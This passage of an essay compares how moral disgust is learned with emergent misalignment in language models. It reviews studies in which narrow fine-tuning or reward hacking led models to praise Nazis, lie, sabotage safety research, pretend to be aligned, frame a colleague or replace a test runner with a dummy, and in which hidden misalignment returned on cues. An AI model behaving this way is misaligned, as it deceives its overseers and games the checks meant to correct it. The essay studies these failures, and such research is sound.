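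The same could happen with disgust, though Byrnes doesn't say so. A child who has grimaced at foul tastes sees a parent grimace at a snail. The parent's grimace brings disgust to mind and makes the child feel it weakly, and a predictor learns from that feeling to associate snails with disgust. If adults also grimace at cheats, the idea of cheating would regularly occur with disgust, with no smell present for the predictor to associate with it instead.

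Another possibility is that people are born with a response to disgusted faces. Byrnes thinks innate responses to facial expressions are unlikely to be the main explanation for social instincts, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That argument isn't very strong for disgust, since a blind child can hear people retch or say "yuck".

If disgust spreads only through weak copies, it should also fade from one generation to the next. Suppose that seeing a person grimace produces 40% of the disgust that person feels. A child's learned disgust then can't rise above 40% of the parent's, however often the child sees the grimace. The next generation would reach 16% of the original level, and the one after that 6.4%. If societies can pass on disgust at harmless foods for many generations, as Kelly claims, something must restore its strength. Parents might exaggerate their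 expressions, for example, or children might have bad experiences of their own.

Other people's facial expressions also can't explain why anyone first grimaced at a cheat, which is Cochrane's objection to the co-opt thesis. The predictor might explain it through overlap between ideas. Byrnes points out that the thought of someone else being punched in the stomach overlaps with the thought of being punched oneself, and so produces a weak cringe. Similarly, if people think of a bribe as dirty money, the idea of the bribe overlaps with the idea of dirt and might produce slight disgust. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if it's right, metaphor would help explain moral disgust even though washing doesn't reliably relieve guilt.

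### Can a belief change a feeling directly?

Carruthers thinks people can acquire new feelings about things without this training. On this view, humans evolved an unusually strong tendency for beliefs and expectations to change how things feel. This tendency helped children adopt their group's values before they could discover for themselves which foods or customs were good for them. A child who believes an act is bad starts to feel bad about it, and other people's approval and disapproval then strengthen the feeling.

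Some of the evidence comes from placebos, which can relieve pain because people expect them to. In the experiment most relevant to disgust, clean air smelled unpleasant to people who expected body odour. In another study, statements such as "Squarefaces are good, Thinfaces are bad" changed children's attitudes to made-up groups, but showing the children these groups alongside pleasant or unpleasant things did not.

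The second result fits poorly with the predictor model, which implies that repeated pairing should work. Byrnes could reply that the unpleasant things were too mild to cause much reaction, and that children have already learned to associate the word "bad" with unpleasant experiences. But if a single sentence can replace years of pairing, words may matter more than smells in learning norms.

Carruthers thinks beliefs also explain why people like an option less after rejecting it, as in the album experiment. Even infants show this effect, and it also occurs when people choose without knowing what the options are. The effect could explain why people like meat less after giving it up, but people who stop eating meat for their health have rejected it too, and they seem to find it less disgusting than moral vegetarians do.

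Carruthers's account explains why something comes to feel bad but not why it comes to feel disgusting, which is its main weakness as an explanation of moral disgust. A child who learns that cheating is bad could as easily feel angry or afraid as disgusted. Byrnes's model can explain the difference because each predictor learns from a particular reaction. The two accounts are compatible, and children may well acquire a general dislike of cheating from what adults tell them and a more specific disgust from how adults react.

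Researchers could test this by telling two groups of children that an unfamiliar, harmless act is wrong. One group would hear it from an adult with a disgusted face, and the other from an adult with an angry face. Some weeks later, the researchers would record the children's faces as they watched someone perform the act, and ask whether they would wear that person's hat. If the children's reactions depend mainly on believing the act is wrong, the two groups should react alike. If Byrnes is right, only the first group should grimace, and any reluctance to wear the hat would suggest that they had learned more than a facial expression.

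## Language models: narrow training signals with broad effects

Byrnes studies the brain mainly to work out how future AI systems might acquire their goals. Language models already allow experiments that nobody can run on disgust. Researchers can train copies of one model with and without a particular signal, then compare what the copies do and what happens inside them. In some of these experiments, training on one narrow task changed how a model behaved in unrelated situations.

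### Fine-tuning and reward

A language model is a network with a great many adjustable values, called weights. In pre-training, it acquires grammar, facts and concepts such as betrayal by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to make similar answers more likely.

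Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But a model can get a high score without doing what the developers intended, which is called reward hacking. For example, if a coding task counts as solved whenever the tests report no errors, a model can get full reward by making its program quit before the tests run.

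### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which users received Python code with security flaws they hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Such broad harmful behaviour after training on a narrow flawed task is called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that it surprised experts surveyed before publication.

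A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code wasn't the cause. A model trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes apparently didn't become misaligned either, so the apparent reason for writing the flawed code mattered as well as the flaws themselves.

The best-known figure for the size of the effect, 20%, is too high. It is the rate at which the model gave misaligned answers to eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

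Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the result in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each. Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned on insecure code both times. Three others did so once. Larger models tended to be more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67), but *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used different harmful datasets and found the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion weights, hundreds of times smaller than Qwen3-235B.

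They also found that misalignment appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding task by step 8 of 40, before its answers to other questions became detectably worse. They conclude that developers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early. This is useful advice, but a model stopped early may already have changed internally in ways that its answers don't yet show.

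Reported rates of misalignment depend heavily on the choice of questions and on the model that judges the answers, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and tested them with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that a second run can come out differently.

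### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect wasn't specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of the model on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in any area produced broad misalignment, and correct ones did not. One model trained on bad car advice advised someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

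They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components called features, which often correspond to recognisable themes. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after the harmful training. They strengthened each of these in the original model and kept the ten that most reliably produced misalignment.

The most powerful feature was a "toxic persona", which was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Its activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad and the models still passed the usual tests. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm.

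Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the many characters, including villains, that a model learns to imitate during pre-training. A villain would plausibly write insecure code, so strengthening the villain feature helps the model match its new training examples. This also makes the model more likely to do the other things villains do.

The error-correcting rule used to explain how disgust could attach to an idea also shows why narrow training might have broad effects. Suppose two features can make insecure code more likely, a general villain feature with an activity of 2 and a specific flawed-code feature with an activity of 1. Each weight changes in proportion to its feature's activity, so the villain weight changes twice as much. The villain feature is also twice as active, so it contributes four times as much to the new behaviour, or 80% of the total. A question about money may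 activate the villain feature but not the flawed-code one, and the model's answer will then change too. The numbers are invented and real networks are far more complicated, but a strong existing feature can account for most of the change in behaviour.

Reinforcement learning provides further evidence that models have already learned a malicious character before the narrow training begins. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers, it too became misaligned. The reward was a single number per answer, which is hardly enough information to describe such a character from scratch. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

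Later research mostly supports this account:

- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When the team searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found stories about villains and domination.
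- A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicts how well aligned its answer will be afterwards, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*
- *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) controlled the whole of pre-training in a small artificial system. Bad behaviour on a hard task spread to other domains more readily if the model had met that behaviour in pre-training. On an easy task, this earlier exposure made little difference.

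Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, infer that training on insecure code also damages a model's ability to portray distinct characters, and doesn't simply swap a good character for a bad one. The training could have both effects. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, compared with 19% before the training and 48% after training on secure code. Its answers as a given character also became less consistent. But much of this loss of consistency also occurred after training on secure code, so it can't by itself explain why models become malicious.

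### When cheating earns the reward

Few developers would train a model to write insecure code on purpose, but a model can learn reward hacking by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on some of the company's real coding tasks, which had exploitable flaws. The researchers revealed the exploits either through hints in the prompt or through artificial documents added to the models' earlier training. Once the models had learned to cheat, they also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned.

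When the training prompt said that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to hack but did not become broadly misaligned. This technique is called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested it on ordinary fine-tuning, and Schreiber and Goldstein report that it cut misalignment from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. As with the educational requests for insecure code, training a model on the same act can have different effects, depending on what the act seems to mean.

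*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both findings in the open model Llama-3.3-70B. It used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned than models trained on a version of the problems without exploits. Adding a prompt that described hacking as "aligned behavior" prevented most of this increase.

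They then tried to get the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. Afterwards, the model described hacking favourably, even when someone argued against it. But when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its final misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without them.

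The documents had some effect of their own before any hacking, so this comparison exaggerates how much they changed the later learning, but they clearly failed to protect the model. Another set of documents, which said that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, worked as intended. Models that read these and then learned to hack gave more consequentialist answers. Jose and Stastny suggest that creating a new association is easier than overriding an old one, although they tested only one model and one set of tasks.

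Similarly, people may hesitate to drink from a bedpan even when they know it is new. A person's or a model's description of a thing can change while the reaction to it stays the same.

Other teams have had trouble reproducing the misalignment itself. The table compares the main studies.

| Study | Models | How they knew about the exploits | Broad misalignment after learning to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
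| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Hints or documents | Strong and consistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Hints, sometimes with documents | Clear increase |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Hints, documents or both | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120b | Found them during training | Almost none |

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports average misalignment rates of 6% to 13% for models that learned to hack in the runs with documents alone. Much of this misalignment came from a single test, in which the model could frame a human colleague for wrongdoing, and one model did so 65% of the time. But some comparison models that had no chance to hack also drifted towards misalignment. In a later discussion, Golechha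 and colleagues agreed that their results on inoculation were too noisy to conclude much from.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov gave two models no information about exploits. The models found many anyway, and one replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. They also cheated on unfamiliar tasks. But reinforcement learning made essentially no difference on six tests of broader misalignment. Both models did become misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples, so they weren't simply resistant to misalignment.

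Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a new character. They suggest that a model may learn from documents about reward hacking to treat many separate tricks as one trait, possibly a villain's. The table fits this idea, since broad misalignment appeared only where models had been told about the exploits. But the studies also differ in their models, tasks and training methods, so a direct test would need to train the same model on the same tasks with and without giving it a name for what it is doing.

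In one related test, researchers told a model that hacking was evil but continued to reward it for hacking. This produced no misalignment either. But the warning came after the model had learned to hack, and the model never mentioned it in its reasoning, so the test was rather weak.

### Misalignment that waits for a cue

Emergent misalignment seems easy to undo. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment almost disappeared. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

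Dubiński and colleagues, who include some of the original discoverers, show that such a model may only look cured. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training examples. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. None of the model's answers to someone bored on a road trip were misaligned, compared with 9% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip.

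Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations also left misalignment that code-related prompts could trigger. After inoculation, the inoculation prompt itself could trigger misalignment, as could harmless prompts with a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. The educational comparison from 2025 also became less reassuring, because GPT-4.1 trained on those examples was misaligned when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

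Of the language model results, this one most closely matches the research on extinction, where a reaction that has faded in one place can return in another. Wang's models may likewise have learned to behave well in ordinary conversation while keeping the old behaviour for prompts that looked like code.

### An old signal with a new effect

None of these experiments shows directly that a model put an existing internal signal to a new use. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They studied backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a problem, often with the word "Wait", and tries another approach. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model that has only been through pre-training, doesn't backtrack, but a version fine-tuned on worked reasoning does.

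The team took reasoning texts containing backtracking and ran them through the base model. They recorded its internal activity shortly before each change of approach, averaged it, and subtracted the average activity over the texts as a whole:

*v* = average activity before backtracking − average activity overall

The result, *v*, is a direction in the base model's internal activity. Ward and colleagues found that adding *v* to the reasoning model's activity made it backtrack much more, but adding it to the base model's activity had no such effect. They also calculated the direction from the reasoning model's own activity, and it was fairly similar to *v* (a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The base model therefore already contained the signal, and fine-tuning seems to have given it a new effect.

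The control experiments make this fairly convincing. Directions taken from other stages of reasoning had much less effect, and *v* did not work simply by making the word "Wait" more likely. But random noise also caused some extra backtracking, which suggests that the reasoning model is easily pushed into it.

This is better evidence of reuse than a brain region that responds to both vomit and theft, because the researchers changed the signal and saw the behaviour change. But it doesn't show what the signal did before. The signal was active throughout the texts, including many places where no backtracking followed, and Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models. The gap is the opposite for reading, where we know what the visual cortex did first but can't trace the individual circuits.

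The kind of reuse also differs, because moral disgust is supposedly an old response that acquired a new trigger, while the model in Ward's experiment acquired a new response to an internal signal it already had.

### Arguing from brains to AI

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, thinks AI researchers can still learn about training signals from the brain. In Marblestone's view, engineers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have explored only a few of the possible signals. The brain may have hundreds or thousands. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to different compartments of its learning centre. Reinforcement learning for language models usually combines all the feedback into one number.

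Marblestone hopes that knowing how innate signals produce kindness in people would help engineers design kind AI. But Byrnes's model applies best to AI that learns continuously, as a brain does, and Marblestone accepts that the model may have little bearing on safety if language models are all that developers need.

Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022, applies a similar argument to AI more directly. Like Byrnes, Turner and Pope think that genes can't refer to learned concepts, so they can't directly specify values such as honesty. Genes can only build simple rewards, such as one for sugar. Each reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. Over time this produces "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. A toddler who has enjoyed juice acquires a juice shard that matters mostly when juice is nearby. Turner and Pope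 conclude that an AI system will acquire whatever habits of thought its reward happened to strengthen, which need not include wanting reward.

Yudelson and Ivanov's results fit shard theory well. Their models learned many tricks that had earned reward but often failed to look for new ways to earn it. Misalignment that appears only on fishing trips also looks like a shard. The broad effects of training on insecure code are harder to predict from the theory, because it gives little basis for estimating how far a learned habit should spread.

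The claim about genes may also be too strong. In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) ask how a designer could build in a reaction to a concept without knowing how the learner will represent it. They note that a beaver raised in a house built a "dam" out of household objects without being taught.

In a simple test, a small network received two million images of letters, in the order the letters appear in English Wikipedia. The images had scrambled pixels and no labels. The network's task was to respond to the word "fnord", which might never have appeared in its input.

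The only built-in knowledge was a table of how often each letter follows each other letter. The network guessed the letter in one image, and from that guess the table gave a prediction for the next letter. Training brought this prediction and the network's guess about the next image closer together. If the network mistook every T for a Q, the predictions would keep failing. Single-letter frequencies were not enough, because some letters, such as H and L, are almost equally common.

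The network detected "fnord" with over 99% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified 82% of single letters. When photographs of things such as apples and beds replaced the letters, it identified only 23%, still well above the 4% expected from guessing. Training often got stuck, so the team trained 64 networks and kept the one with the lowest error.

Pickett's experiment shows that a preset signal can be matched to a learned concept through that concept's relations to other concepts, without the innate detector that Byrnes's model requires. For this to explain moral disgust, genes would have to encode how social concepts relate to each other, and those relations would have to stay stable for many generations. This is conceivable for betrayal, which always involves trust followed by a loss, but much less plausible for tax evasion. The researchers also gave the network an advantage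 no animal has, information about how often the trigger word would appear in the test.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The obvious way to compare disgust with AI training is to match each part of Byrnes's model with a part of the training process.

| Disgust | Language model | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Innate reaction, such as nausea | Reward | Fairly well, since both are signals that the learner doesn't choose. Ordinary fine-tuning has examples instead. |
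| Learned predictor | Value estimate, a learned forecast of reward | Poorly in these experiments |
| New elicitors | Generalisation to new prompts | Partly, since behaviour spreads and not a reaction to an object |

Jose and Stastny used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens the better ones. Some reinforcement learning systems learn to forecast reward, but GRPO has nothing that corresponds to the predictor that links disgust to ideas. The two cases are therefore more alike in their results than in their mechanisms.

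The order of events also differs. A child can feel disgust before understanding betrayal, and can be disgusted by betrayal only after learning the concept. A language model already has most of its concepts when fine-tuning begins, so the training may only have to strengthen a character the model can already produce. That may be why a few thousand examples, or a single score per answer, can have such wide effects.

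In Byrnes's model, learning changes what triggers disgust, but the gape stays the same. Language models have no separate, fixed response of this kind. Training changes the weights that produce all of a model's behaviour, so it can change what the model does as well as when it does it. A model trained on insecure code answers a question about boredom in a way it rarely did before, rather than treating it as a question about code.

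The brain's innate systems also keep correcting what a person has learned, and they control when learning happens. Marblestone describes songbirds whose dopamine neurons signal mistakes when the bird practises alone, but stop signalling them when it sings to a mate. Most language models, however, stop learning once developers release them. If a model has learned something harmful, people have to notice the problem and retrain the model, and Dubiński's results show how easily they could miss it.

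Finally, natural selection has shaped disgust over a very long time. Animals whose reactions let in too many parasites, or rejected too much good food, left fewer descendants. A reward for passing coding tests has no such history. Developers do discard rewards that work badly, but after only a few rounds and only for faults they can see. There is therefore less reason to expect such a reward to match what its designers care about, and reward hacking shows that it often doesn't.

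### Predictions that survive

Some predictions don't depend on these differences. If a signal spreads through existing associations, it should affect things the learner already connects, even if they have little in common on the surface. The persona experiments support this, as does the finding that activity before training predicts behaviour afterwards. Someone who already thinks of bribes as dirty money should therefore learn disgust at bribery more easily than someone who thinks of them as gifts.

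How an act is described during learning should also matter. Inoculation prompting is good evidence for this in language models, at least under ordinary conditions, and it strengthens the case for the proposed experiment in which children hear rule-breaking called "dirty" or "unfair". Jose and Stastny's results suggest, more specifically, that the word should have more effect at the moment of the offence than in a general lesson beforehand.

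A learned reaction that seems to have disappeared should return when there is a reminder of the original learning. Researchers have now observed this in both animals and language models, which learn in very different ways, so it may be common to many systems that learn from examples.

The parts of a response should also be able to spread separately. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment can differ in whether they deceive, discriminate or give dangerous advice, much as people may grimace at a cheat without feeling sick. But the resemblance is loose, because disgust consists of distinct bodily reactions that existed before it spread to social norms, and nobody has found equivalent parts in a language model.
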